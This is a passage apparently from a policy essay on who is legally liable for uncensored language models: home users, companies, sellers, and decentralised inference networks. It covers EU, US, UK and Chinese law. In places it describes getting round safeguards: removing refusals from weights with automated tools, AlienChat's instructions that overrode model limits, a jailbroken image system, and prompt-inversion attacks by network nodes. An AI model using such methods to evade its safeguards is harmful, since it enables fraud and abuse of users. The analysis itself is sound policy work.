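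California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, could apply sooner. In force since 1 January 2026, it defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, with no requirement for payment or a minimum number of users. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. If Anna set up a role-play character for a friend in Los Angeles, she could be an operator and have to maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide. A user who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

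In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 could cover her server if friends can see one another's generated stories, because it applies to services of any size where users encounter content from other users. She would then have to assess the risk of illegal content. She could avoid this by giving each friend a private chat with no way to share stories.

Anna can now read her friends' conversations if the program saves them. If one of them wrote about wanting to die and the model encouraged him, his family could ask what she had seen. A negligence claim would still be hard to win, since courts do not generally require one friend to supervise another. Her legal risk is small, but it now also depends on how her friends use the model.

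### A company that uses it for staff

When Anna's employer installs the model on its server for staff, the company becomes a deployer. It must take measures to support its employees' understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the Act has made clear that it does not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. If the company assembled the system itself for its own use, it may also be the provider.

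The heavier duties depend on what the staff do with the model. A company that uses it to draft advertisements has few, but one that uses it to rank job applicants is running a high-risk system and must meet requirements on testing, human oversight and record-keeping from 2 December 2027. A company that puts a general-purpose system to this use normally becomes the provider of the high-risk system. If the original provider clearly ruled out that use, it does not have to help the company comply. The system's risk category does not depend on whether the model refuses requests.

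Refusals matter more in employment law. In Britain, if an employee gets the model to write a sexual story about a colleague and sends it round the office, the colleague could bring a harassment claim against the company. The Equality Act 2010 gives an employer a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct. A company that chose a model without refusals, added no filter and gave staff no rules would struggle to use that defence.

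National market surveillance authorities, rather than the European Commission's AI Office, would enforce the AI Act against a company that runs an unrelated developer's uncensored model. The AI Office supervises a system only in limited cases, mainly where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, this power also covers systems that form part of very large online platforms.

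### A company that sells access

The company now puts the model on a website and charges the public a monthly fee. SC Media, a security news site, described one such service, which sold access to open-weight models without their refusals. It offered an optional moderation layer but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. A co-founder said the aim was to let people defending computer systems work as fast as possible, while critics expected people to use it for harm.

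Anna's employer is now clearly a provider under the AI Act, and it also offers a service to consumers. It must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and mark the text its system generates so that machines can detect it. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not remove these duties. The company may also be liable under product liability rules for a model it built into its product. In the United States, it would struggle to claim the immunity that protects hosts of other people's content, because its own system composes the answers.

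Several American states regulate companion chatbots. California requires operators to maintain a procedure that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or urging them to have sex. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for dealing with suicide and self-harm and reminders that the companion is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. California's law would cover a company that sold the model as a virtual girlfriend, but not one whose customers use it to write code.

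The UK's Online Safety Act has gaps for chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers services where users can share a chatbot's output or create characters for others, and services that search several websites. It does not cover a chatbot that only answers one person at a time. The Act also requires sites that publish their own pornography to check users' ages, unless the material is only text. In November 2025 Ofcom issued a £50,000 fine to the operator of a site that undresses people in photographs, for failing to check ages. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so operators should not rely on the gap for one-to-one chatbots.

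### The EU ban on intimate and child abuse imagery

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans.

A provider breaks the law if its system is intended for either purpose. It also breaks the law if the system predictably and repeatedly produces such material, users can get that material without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for a banned purpose. A furniture company can therefore use an image model that doesn't refuse requests to design its catalogue, even if the model's provider should have added safeguards.

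The regulation's recitals list refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with cleaner training data, filters on prompts and outputs, and systems for detecting abuse. No single one is compulsory, so a company could sell access to an image model without refusals if its other safeguards reliably prevented the banned material and it dealt with reported misuse. Under the recitals, safeguards need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk enough.

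The ban largely leaves out text. It covers images, video, audio and "similar material", and the EU's definition of child abuse material in the second ban concerns visual depictions and live performances. A company selling a text model would probably fall under the ban only if it added something like an image generator or a voice copied from a real person.

For a developer of an open-weight image model, much depends on what counts as significant technical modification, which the regulation does not define. Removing the refusals may change the weights considerably but take a user only a few minutes with an automated tool. If courts judge modification by the user's effort, the developer will need safeguards that are harder to remove, but if they judge it by the change to the model, refusals might be enough. The ban applies to systems rather than models, so a developer that publishes only weights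 can also argue that it is outside the ban.

Before the regulation was adopted, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers should not be liable for other people's misuse if they had taken appropriate precautions and their systems did not explicitly help users make such images. The final text partly adopts this position. If someone bypasses the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals use open-source release as the example. But the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to the ban.

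Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and mid-sized firms. Enforcement is harder against an anonymous website outside the EU. Victims may also have trouble proving their case. Semenzin, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, said that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. Under the regulation, only systems intended to produce intimate images are expected to have means of collecting and demonstrating consent.

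The ban does not apply to private individuals in the same way, because someone who makes such an image at home for personal reasons is not a deployer. Those cases are left to national criminal law.

| Anna's model | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone at home | None, normally | Criminal law on fraud and illegal material | Police, usually after finding the device |
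| Shared with friends for free | Probably none | Possible duties under companion chatbot and online safety laws | Police; a regulator; an injured friend |
| Used by a company's staff | Deployer, possibly also provider | Staff training in AI; data protection; employment law; more for high-risk uses | National AI and data protection authorities; staff |
| Sold to the public | Provider | All relevant rules on transparency, banned imagery, companion chatbots, data protection and consumer safety | National regulators; US attorneys general; customers and victims |

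### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies sell access to the same uncensored text model. One runs every request and answer through a filter that blocks sexual content involving minors, sends people in crisis to a helpline and flags apparent attempts at fraud. The other sends every request straight to the model.

In California, the first company probably complies with the companion chatbot law if the filter works, while the second has no obvious way to comply. A filter or a separate program can satisfy the law, which does not require the model itself to refuse. If both companies add image generation, the same applies to the EU ban. A company can replace the safeguards that a modifier removed from the weights by running software it controls around the model.

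For most other harmful text, neither company has broken a specific rule in the EU or the United States. A victim of fraud would have to sue for negligence, and would have a better claim against the second company, since the first company's filter is evidence that a practical safeguard existed. The first company also faces some risk because it knows what its filter flagged. A victim could ask why it did nothing about a customer flagged 40 times.

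*Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggests that courts will pay close attention to safeguards around the model. The judge let the mother pursue claims that the app was defective, including because it failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to report problems. An operator can add both safeguards to any model. The case settled in January 2026, along with cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. The app's model was not an uncensored copy, but someone suing the operator of one could make the same complaints and add that the operator had chosen a model without refusals.

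### The closest ruling so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the operator of a text model whose weights had been changed to remove its refusals. The closest case is in China. On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison sentences of four years and 18 months for two people behind AlienChat, a companion app (扬子晚报, *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变*, 2026). The app used a language model from abroad, and its makers had written standing instructions that overrode the model's limits. The reports do not mention any change to the weights or whether they were public.

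AlienChat had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and took 3.63 million yuan in fees. Police examined 12,495 conversation segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, but the sample left out the 92,000 users who did not pay.

One defendant's lawyer told the South China Morning Post that his client had not intended to build a pornographic chatbot, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The defence also argued that the defendant had edited the instructions to make the characters more lifelike, and that private conversations between a user and a machine harmed nobody else. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reported the trial court's reply that the makers knew what the app was producing and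 had technical control over it. The app ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them, which encouraged long conversations.

Chinese prosecutors charged the pair with disseminating obscene material, but the trial court convicted them of producing it. IT之家's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* reports that the appeal court settled on producing and disseminating. The trial court had accepted that private chats were not typical dissemination because nothing circulated between users, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月*, which carries a notice that it was generated by AI.

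Selling explicit text is a crime in China, but adults in most Western countries may lawfully buy erotic fiction, so the Shanghai ruling is a poor guide to what a European or American court would do. The courts' reasoning about control may be more useful elsewhere, because an operator anywhere could claim that the user and the model wrote the text between them. The Shanghai courts did not accept that argument from people who had designed their service to produce explicit text. China also has a rule, in force since August 2023, that makes providers of generative AI services responsible as producers of online content.

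In a second Chinese case, a court in Zhejiang province sentenced six people for selling obscene images made with a system whose safety controls they had bypassed. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports hundreds of thousands of images. 新浪网's *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑* (2026), which reposts an account from a Chinese prosecutors' office, reports tens of thousands, with takings of just over 170,000 yuan. The lower figure is probably more reliable.

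### Is choosing an uncensored model evidence of fault?

Choosing an uncensored model does not appear to break any of these laws by itself. The EU's imagery ban explicitly allows deployers to use systems that lack adequate safeguards if the purpose is lawful. A court could still treat the choice as evidence of what an operator intended or should have foreseen, and the operator's reasons would then matter. A security firm that needs a model to analyse malicious code has a good reason to avoid refusals, while the operator of an app for lonely teenagers would find the choice much harder to explain.

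In the American copyright case *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software were liable for users' infringement if they had promoted that use. The Court counted the companies' failure to try to filter out infringing files as supporting evidence of intent, but said this would not be enough alone if the software had substantial lawful uses. If courts applied the same approach to language models, an operator's advertising would matter more than its model. The slogan "No refusals for novelists" would be easier to defend than "answers what the others won't, no questions asked".

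Negligence does not require intent, so the operator's choice of an uncensored model could count for more here. An operator that buys a product labelled "uncensored" can hardly claim it did not expect harmful requests to succeed. *Responsibility follows control* compares rules for AI with those for alcohol. In many American states, a bar can be held liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. By that analogy, an operator may offer an uncensored model, as a bar may serve strong drink, but is at fault if it ignores signs that a particular customer is dangerous.

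The operator could also argue that choosing an uncensored model made no difference because an ordinary model would have answered the same question. This would be a good defence for a question about knives but a weak one for a question about explosives, because ordinary models usually refuse to answer that.

Sokhansanj proposes safe harbours, which would protect operators from liability if they took specified precautions. This would help small operators who cannot afford a court case to find out whether their filter was good enough. But lawmakers would need to keep the list of precautions up to date, or operators would go on using filters that no longer worked.

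### Logs, age checks and customer checks

Logs can help an operator find a customer who is planning an attack and can show that it acted, but they can also prove that it knew of a danger and did nothing. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In Shanghai, saved conversations were the main evidence against the operators.

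An operator could try to avoid this by keeping no logs, but it would then struggle to correct misuse, which the EU's imagery ban requires it to do. In the US, by contrast, an online service must report apparent child abuse material that it learns of but does not have to search for it, so a service that never looks may never have to report any. In the EU, an operator that does keep logs must have a legal basis and keep no more personal data than it needs. An employer that reads every prompt its staff type could break data protection law while trying to prevent misuse.

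Age checks raise a similar problem, because California's extra protections for minors apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor. An operator that never asks users' ages may have fewer duties under this law than one that does, although *Garcia* suggests that failing to ask could itself be a defect. European regulators have been stricter. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks.

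Identity checks would drive away many of the customers who choose an uncensored service for privacy. They also show little about what someone intends to do. The manager and the fraudster who ask for the same fake bank email may both have valid passports. But if the fraudster's victim goes to the police, an operator that checked identities can at least give the police a name.

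## Who is accountable when many machines share the work?

In decentralised inference, many independently owned machines, or nodes, run a model together and no single company provides the service, so some networks have no operator that could check a customer's identity. A network can split the model into blocks and pass each request through all of them, or it can send each whole request to one of many paid machines. Networks that send whole requests usually have a company in the middle that can read them, refuse them and answer a legal claim. If the network splits the model, there may be nobody in that position except the user.

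### Splitting one model between strangers

A language model runs its layers in order. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes the numbers and passes them to the next layer, so neighbouring layers can run on different computers as long as the numbers can be sent between them. *Petals* (2022) describes an early system that works this way. The system divides participants into clients, who want to use a model, and servers, who each hold some of its layers on a graphics card. It was meant to run models such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and needs over 350 GB of memory.

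A smaller example shows how the work divides. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs:

70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 GB

Llama 2 70B is too large for one gaming card, but five nodes could share its 80 layers. Each node would hold 16 layers, which take up 7 GB.

Suppose the office manager asks this network for a sample fake bank email. A program on the manager's computer splits the request into tokens and looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each one. It sends the lists to the node with layers 1 to 16, which passes its results to the node with layers 17 to 32, and so on. After layer 80, the last node sends its results back to the manager's program, which uses them to pick the next token and repeats the process.

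At 16 bits per number, each list takes up about 16 KB, while the 35 GB of weights stay where they are. A single computer with too little graphics memory would have to keep fetching weights from slower memory. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) report in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* that Petals ran up to ten times faster than this method for interactive use.

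The obstacle is delay, because every new token has to visit every node:

time per token ≥ (number of nodes + 1) × delay per trip

If each trip across the internet takes 50 milliseconds, five nodes need at least 300 milliseconds per token, or about three tokens a second. At 10 milliseconds per trip, the maximum is about 17 tokens a second. Computing time slows generation further. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports about one token a second for Petals running BLOOM, and others report about five a second for systems of this type.

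Newer systems try to send data between machines less often, or to send less each time. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few nodes per request as possible and keeps them in the same region. With a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, it handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system (0.40 a second against 0.11). The paper's summary mentions real volunteer nodes, but the seven gaming cards in the test were in data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. Home connections are slower, and home computers go to sleep. Most of the team work for Gradient, the company behind Parallax. BloomBee, the system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), compresses the intermediate results without losing any information.

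Reliability is a problem too. If each of the five nodes is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are online only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With three copies of every block, the full model is available 99.5% of the time, but the network needs 15 machines.

These limits matter for the question of danger because the most capable open models have far more than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, at about 1,400 GB, would need 70 nodes holding 20 GB each. At 50 milliseconds a trip, one token would take more than three and a half seconds, and a 500-token answer would take about half an hour. A program can reduce the number of trips by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks together, but a network of home computers is still an unlikely way to run such a model.

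Petals seems to be past its peak. In mid-2026, the software index Ecosyste.ms showed that nobody had updated the project's main code for over a year.

### Sending whole requests to paid machines

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which each machine runs a complete model small enough for one graphics card. A job goes through five steps:

1. The owner of a card, or worker, signs a quote giving its hardware, models, opening hours and price. A gateway, which sits between workers and customers, tests whether the worker can deliver.
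2. A customer sends the gateway a request with a deadline and a maximum price, and says whether outside machines may read it.
3. The gateway picks a worker and signs a record of the job before sending it. The record identifies the exact weights and contains a digital fingerprint of the input.
4. The worker runs the model and returns the answer. Worker and gateway both sign a receipt.
5. Once the receipt is in a public log, a random number decides whether an auditor will check the job. The worker gets the money after a waiting period if nobody disputes the result.

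None of the five steps includes a check for harmful requests. The gateway chooses workers by price, deadline, risk and whether the model is already loaded.

Lin and Zhang point to BeeNet, a live network, as an early version of their idea. According to its own documents, BeeNet offers one interface to customers, sorts jobs by sensitivity, audits workers by repeating some of their work, holds earnings for seven days and pays contributors 70% of the price. Lin and Zhang could not check how it works inside. All 32 requests they sent succeeded, but every reply carried the same hardware label, so the test could not show how independent owners' machines behave.

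The economics of such a market favour a strong gateway. At BeeNet's prices, an owner earns $0.056 per million tokens. A 350-watt card answering one request at a time, at 100 tokens a second, uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them, even at a cheap $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Answering several requests together, at 400 tokens a second, cuts the cost to $0.019. At $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, closer to what many European households pay, even the faster rate costs $0.073, which is more than the owner earns. Owners therefore need someone to collect enough requests to keep their cards busy. Lin and Zhang call this the gateway's core task, and whoever does it well will see a lot of traffic.

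### What a node can see

A paid worker in this market can read the prompts it receives and could copy or sell them. Lin and Zhang admit this, and would send jobs to outside workers only if the customer has agreed. Sensitive jobs would stay on the operator's own machines or ones the customer trusts. Lin and Zhang hope to add a confidential option later, using hardware that hides data from the machine's owner.

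*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt is not private from a node that holds only some of the model's layers, even though the node receives lists of numbers instead of text. In the paper's scenario, four participants share a model. One does its share of the work correctly but keeps the numbers it receives and later tries to reconstruct the prompt. Because the weights are public, this participant can run the earlier layers itself on a guessed input, compare the result with the recorded numbers and adjust the guess until they match. It then converts the guess into tokens, trying the most likely candidates first and favouring ones that make readable sentences.

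Reconstruction is harder for nodes later in the chain, but the last of the four still recovered 88.4% of the tokens in prompts from a set of airline reviews, using a Llama model with 65 billion parameters. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. When the user had adapted the model privately and the attacker knew only part of the changes, accuracy was still about 85%. Adding random noise to the numbers left accuracy at 79.5%, and Qu and colleagues found that standard defences either spoiled the model's answers or required too many resources.

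Recovering 88.4% of tokens reveals what a prompt is about, though not every detail. If errors fell at random, the chance of recovering a ten-token account number perfectly would be about 29%. In the five-node example, the last node's operator would also need the other 28 GB of weights to test guesses, and people join these networks because they lack that much memory. Someone who wanted to snoop could save the numbers and rent a large computer later, but an ordinary volunteer would probably never try.

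Petals warns in its documentation that other participants could recover or alter inputs and outputs. It asks people not to send sensitive data through the public network and suggests a private network of trusted people instead. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, a pool that rewards contributors with credits, offers the same level of privacy as Petals' public network.

| Part of the network | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can log |
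|---|---|---|---|
| Node holding some layers | Numbers; the prompt only after a deliberate attack | A whole model or a connection, but hardly a particular request | Numbers, times and the addresses it deals with |
| Gateway | Normally the full prompt and answer | Any customer or request | Everything it handles |
| Paid worker | The full prompt and answer | Any job | Everything it runs |
| Payment service | Who paid whom, when and how much | A customer or a seller | Payments |

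The owner of a node that holds only some of a model's layers can still choose which model to support. Petals offers several well-known models "or their derivatives", which is broad enough to include uncensored copies. An owner can decline to host an uncensored copy's layers, but after agreeing to host them, can hardly accept a manager's request and refuse a fraudster's.

### Checking that a worker did the work

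Payment gives workers a reason to cheat, for instance by running a small, cheap model in place of the one the customer chose. Bitcoin has an easier version of this problem, because its computers do work that is hard to produce and quick to check. Checking a model's answer generally means running the model again. Lin and Zhang therefore try to make cheating unprofitable and accept that most jobs will go unchecked. Their condition is:

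chance of an audit × chance that the audit catches a cheat × money at stake ≥ gain from cheating

A worker caught cheating mainly loses its own unpaid earnings. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment has 14,000 payments outstanding. If an audit catches 90% of cheats and cheating on a job gains at most the price of that job, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to remove the profit from cheating. That is about one audit a week, or two if doubled for safety. A worker doing ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the weekly number of audits stays the same. New workers have earned nothing yet, so auditors check nearly all of their first jobs.

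Mistakes are the weak point. An honest worker who fails an audit loses the same earnings as a cheat. At the lowest audit rate that still deters cheating, this costs honest workers on average:

share of honest jobs wrongly failed ÷ share of cheats caught

With 1% and 90%, that is 1.1% of their income. If workers will tolerate losing only 1%, no audit rate can both deter cheats and keep honest workers. Two honest runs of the same model can give different text on different hardware, so errors are most likely in a network of mixed home computers. BeeNet gave identical answers in repeated tests, but the tests used only one type of graphics card.

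The calculation assumes that auditors do not collude with workers and that a cheating worker gains only the computing it saves. A worker who sells users' prompts could gain much more, and repeating the worker's computation would not expose the sale. Splitting a model between nodes adds another risk, because a single node can change the final text by altering its numbers.

These checks help a customer who wants the right model, but they do little for a victim. A worker who faithfully runs an uncensored model passes every audit, whatever the customer asked for. The public log contains receipts and digital fingerprints but no prompts or answers. An investigator who already has the fraudster's prompt and the job record could confirm that they match, but could not use the log to recover an unknown prompt. The service keeps the original inputs, which an audit may need, only until the waiting period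 ends. With a seven-day period, the service will no longer have them if a victim goes to the police after two weeks.

### Who is the operator?

In a market for whole requests, the gateway is the obvious candidate for accountability. If it offers the service under its own name, it is probably the provider of an AI system under the EU's AI Act, just as it would be if it ran the models on rented cloud servers. If it sold companion characters to users in California, it would also fall under California's companion chatbot law. In either case the gateway would have the duties of an ordinary operator, and using other people's graphics cards does not pass those duties on to the cards' owners.

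A paid worker looks more like a subcontractor. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that has someone else process personal data must choose a firm or person offering sufficient guarantees and have a contract with them. A gateway serving European customers could hardly do this with workers it knows only by a cryptographic key, so to comply it would have to know who they are.

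When strangers each hold a few layers, nobody runs the whole model for the user. The developer of the program on the user's computer comes closest, because that program makes the scattered weights usable. If the developer publishes it under their own name as part of a business, a regulator could call them the provider. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems would then remove most of the duties, unless the system falls into one of the Act's regulated categories. The developer also sees none of the requests. A node owner fits neither of the Act's main roles, since holding a few layers is not really supplying a system or using one.

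| Part | Closest legal role | What would strengthen a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Provider of the system (EU); chatbot operator (California) | Ignoring reports of misuse, or advertising for it |
| Paid worker | Subcontractor; processor of personal data (EU) | Copying prompts, or secretly substituting a worse model |
| Node holding some layers | None that fits well | Knowing that the network mainly serves a criminal purpose |
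| Author of the client program | Possibly provider (EU); software maker (US) | Running the network as well as writing the program |
| Token holder | Customer, investor or business partner | Voting on what the network offers and sharing its income |
| Payment service | Regulated financial firm | Continuing after learning that it is handling the proceeds of crime |

Some networks pay for computing with their own digital currency, so they have token holders as well as users and operators. Qu and colleagues mention Nesa, a start-up that combined shared inference with a blockchain to make it harder to censor. Neither BeeNet nor Lin and Zhang's design needs a token. Someone who buys tokens only to pay for answers is a customer, while someone who votes on which models the network offers and takes a share of the fees is closer to an owner. Under the partnership law of most American states, people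 who carry on a business together for profit can be partners without meaning to be, and are then personally liable for its debts. Whether token holders count as partners would depend on what their tokens let them do.

### What a claim would need to prove

Suppose the fraudster used the five-node network and the victim found all five owners. The victim has an unusually good argument about causation, because every block of layers had to run to produce the email. The owners would answer that other nodes held copies of the same layers, so the fraudster would have got the email without them. Their better defence is that none of them knew what the numbers meant.

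American law gives that defence a lot of weight. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies for helping the group behind it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that offering a service to everyone, and failing to stop terrorists they knew were using it, did not amount to knowing and substantial help with that attack. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court relied on general principles about helping others do wrong. A node owner who has only heard that criminals use the network knows less than those companies did.

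Section 230 is a less certain defence, since it does not protect anyone partly responsible for creating the content, and a node that ran 16 of 80 layers did part of the computing. But in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said a service loses protection by contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful. An owner who ran standard layers without choosing the request could argue that the illegality came from the user. A paid worker who had chosen an uncensored model and could read the request would have a harder time making that argument.

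Europe's Digital Services Act protects companies from liability when they merely carry other people's data, provided they do not select or modify it. A node modifies the data it receives, so this protection fits it badly. The protection might fit a relay, which in Lin and Zhang's design only forwards traffic between the network and workers at home.

The EU's new product liability directive could also make a paid worker liable. It treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to function and the manufacturer has authorised the connection. A worker's computing might count as such a service. If the worker secretly ran a smaller model than the gateway ordered and its false medical advice injured someone, the victim could then claim against both the worker and the gateway. A failed audit would help prove the case. If the worker ran exactly what the gateway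 ordered, the fault would lie with the model or with the gateway's choice of it.

Privacy claims are more promising against a node that holds layers, because Qu and colleagues' results affect whether the numbers are personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed may be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on whether each has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. A node that can reconstruct a prompt containing a patient's name may have such means, but a volunteer with one small graphics card could reasonably say they do not.

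In most of these claims, what a participant knows matters more than how much of the computing it does. If the police tell a gateway that a particular customer is sending fraudulent emails, the gateway can close the account, and it will struggle to defend itself if it does not. If they tell a node owner that somebody on the network is a fraudster, the owner cannot identify which of the numbers the node processes belong to that person, and can only stay or leave the network.

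### Machines their owners left open

Some computers do work for strangers without the owner's agreement. Ollama, the program running on the exposed machines described earlier, has no built-in password. The standard instructions for its official container, a packaged version for servers, also open it to outside connections. Unless a firewall blocks those connections, anyone who finds the machine can use its models at the owner's expense.

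Xu and colleagues counted 10,473 open machines on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026, a rise of 53%. In between, the count peaked at 16,821 in April 2025 and fell to about 11,500 by July. In its own scan, SentinelLABS found that a persistent core of about 23,000 machines produced most of the activity.

Many of these machines would be of little use to a criminal. By January 2026 about 6,400 of them a day, or some 40%, listed a model with only 135 million parameters, far too small for most serious work. Others could be more dangerous than a chatbot. SentinelLABS found that nearly half advertised the ability to use tools, such as running code or connecting to other software, so a stranger might reach the owner's files as well as the model.

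An uncensored model on a machine is weak evidence against the machine's owner if the program that runs the model has an open interface. Visitors can use that interface to download, copy and delete models, so a stranger may have put the model there. A fraudster could also use the machine to write emails, and the trail would lead to a household that knew nothing about them.

The owner has not offered anyone a service, so the AI Act's duties for providers fit poorly. A victim could argue that leaving the machine open was careless. In similar cases, American courts have long disagreed over whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car is liable when a thief crashes it, though most have said no. The stranger's liability also depends on the country. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer while knowing that the use is unauthorised. In the US, it is less clear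 that entering a machine with no password breaks the federal hacking law, because an appeals court in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) thought that collecting data from public web pages probably did not.

Nobody knows how many of these machines are in homes. SentinelLABS used two classifications, one placing 56% in networks that include household internet providers and the other placing 32% in telecom and residential networks. It left between a sixth and a fifth of the machines unclassified. Xu and colleagues could link only about 10% of addresses to household or telephone companies, but 57% had no registered name. Among addresses that stayed visible for more than 180 days, 1.1% appeared to be residential. This suggests that the long-lasting machines are mostly rented servers, although a home computer whose address keeps changing would not be counted as long-lasting.

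### Does decentralisation end accountability?

SentinelLABS says that no central action could switch these machines off, because they are spread over thousands of networks. That is right about switching them all off at once, but much less convincing as a claim that nobody can reduce their number. SentinelLABS also describes a "governance inversion", in which responsibility is spread across thousands of owners while almost all of them depend on a few model families from a handful of developers.

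Hosting companies could do a lot, since by Xu and colleagues' figures ten of them accounted for 47% of all daily sightings, and the top five for about a third. They can scan their own networks, warn customers and, if their terms allow it, cut off a machine. Alibaba Cloud, the largest, is Chinese, Akamai is American and Hetzner is German, so a single government could reach only part of the total. But warning a customer about an open port is ordinary security work and needs no agreement on what a model may generate.

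Software makers could help by changing default settings, because a safer default could spread as new machines replace old ones. About 6% of the population turns over every day, and newcomers often bring newer software. In seven months, the share of machines running versions affected by one flaw dropped from 55% to 24%, mostly through turnover. Updates in place were rare, reaching at most 2.9% of machines running a version with a known flaw during the study. A safer default would not reach everyone, since the most common version over the whole year was one from 2024.

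Paid networks depend on gateways to bring in customers and on payment companies to process payments. Pressure from payment companies led one model-sharing site to ban image models of real people, as described earlier. Card companies and regulated currency exchanges must identify their customers, so they can often supply a name when a gateway cannot. Payment in a digital currency that never passes through an exchange weakens this check, but workers normally need to convert their earnings at some point to pay for electricity.

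Lin and Zhang argue that a useful service first needs somebody answerable for delivery. They plan to hand over four powers one at a time: owning the computers, keeping the records, judging the work and releasing the money. At the final stage, several operators would share one set of rules, so the network would survive the loss of any one of them. Each customer would still reach the network through an operator. A victim would have more companies to sort through, and if a regulator closed one operator's gateway, its customers might move to another with looser rules.

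The hardest case is a private network. Five friends could link their gaming computers and run a 70-billion-parameter uncensored model, more capable than any of them could run alone, without a gateway, a payment or a rented server. Outsiders would see no more of it than of a model running on one laptop. But if one friend used it for fraud, the other four computers would have done part of the computation, and each could have kept a record of when it did so and for whom. Someone running a small model on their own laptop leaves no such records on other people's computers.

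## Should release be restricted, or control applied later?

Rules that apply after release must bind someone, such as an operator or a repository. When one person runs a small uncensored model at home, the rules can bind only the user. Publishing the weights is the last decision that affects every copy, and in 2026 companies and governments argued over who should be able to limit it. Few of them defended a general ban on open weights. For uncensored copies, the main disagreement is over what should happen when tests show that a particular model is dangerous.

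### The July letters

Moonshot set off the argument when it began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. The model came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the commerce secretary and the president's science adviser to oppose a ban, which they said could create a monopoly for a few AI giants (The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*).

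The better-known letter came two days later, and its text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Counts of its signatories differ because the list kept growing. The Indian Express reported 25 firms, PPC Land 77 by 27 July, and Microsoft more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic the only leading AI lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

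The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

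That last request is the weak part of the letter. A regulator that waits for a demonstrated harm can still have a closed model switched off, but if the weights were published, other people will already have copies. The signatories also don't say what a developer should do if its own tests find the danger before release. Many of them would gain from wider use of open models, as Shepard (2026) notes of chipmakers such as Nvidia.

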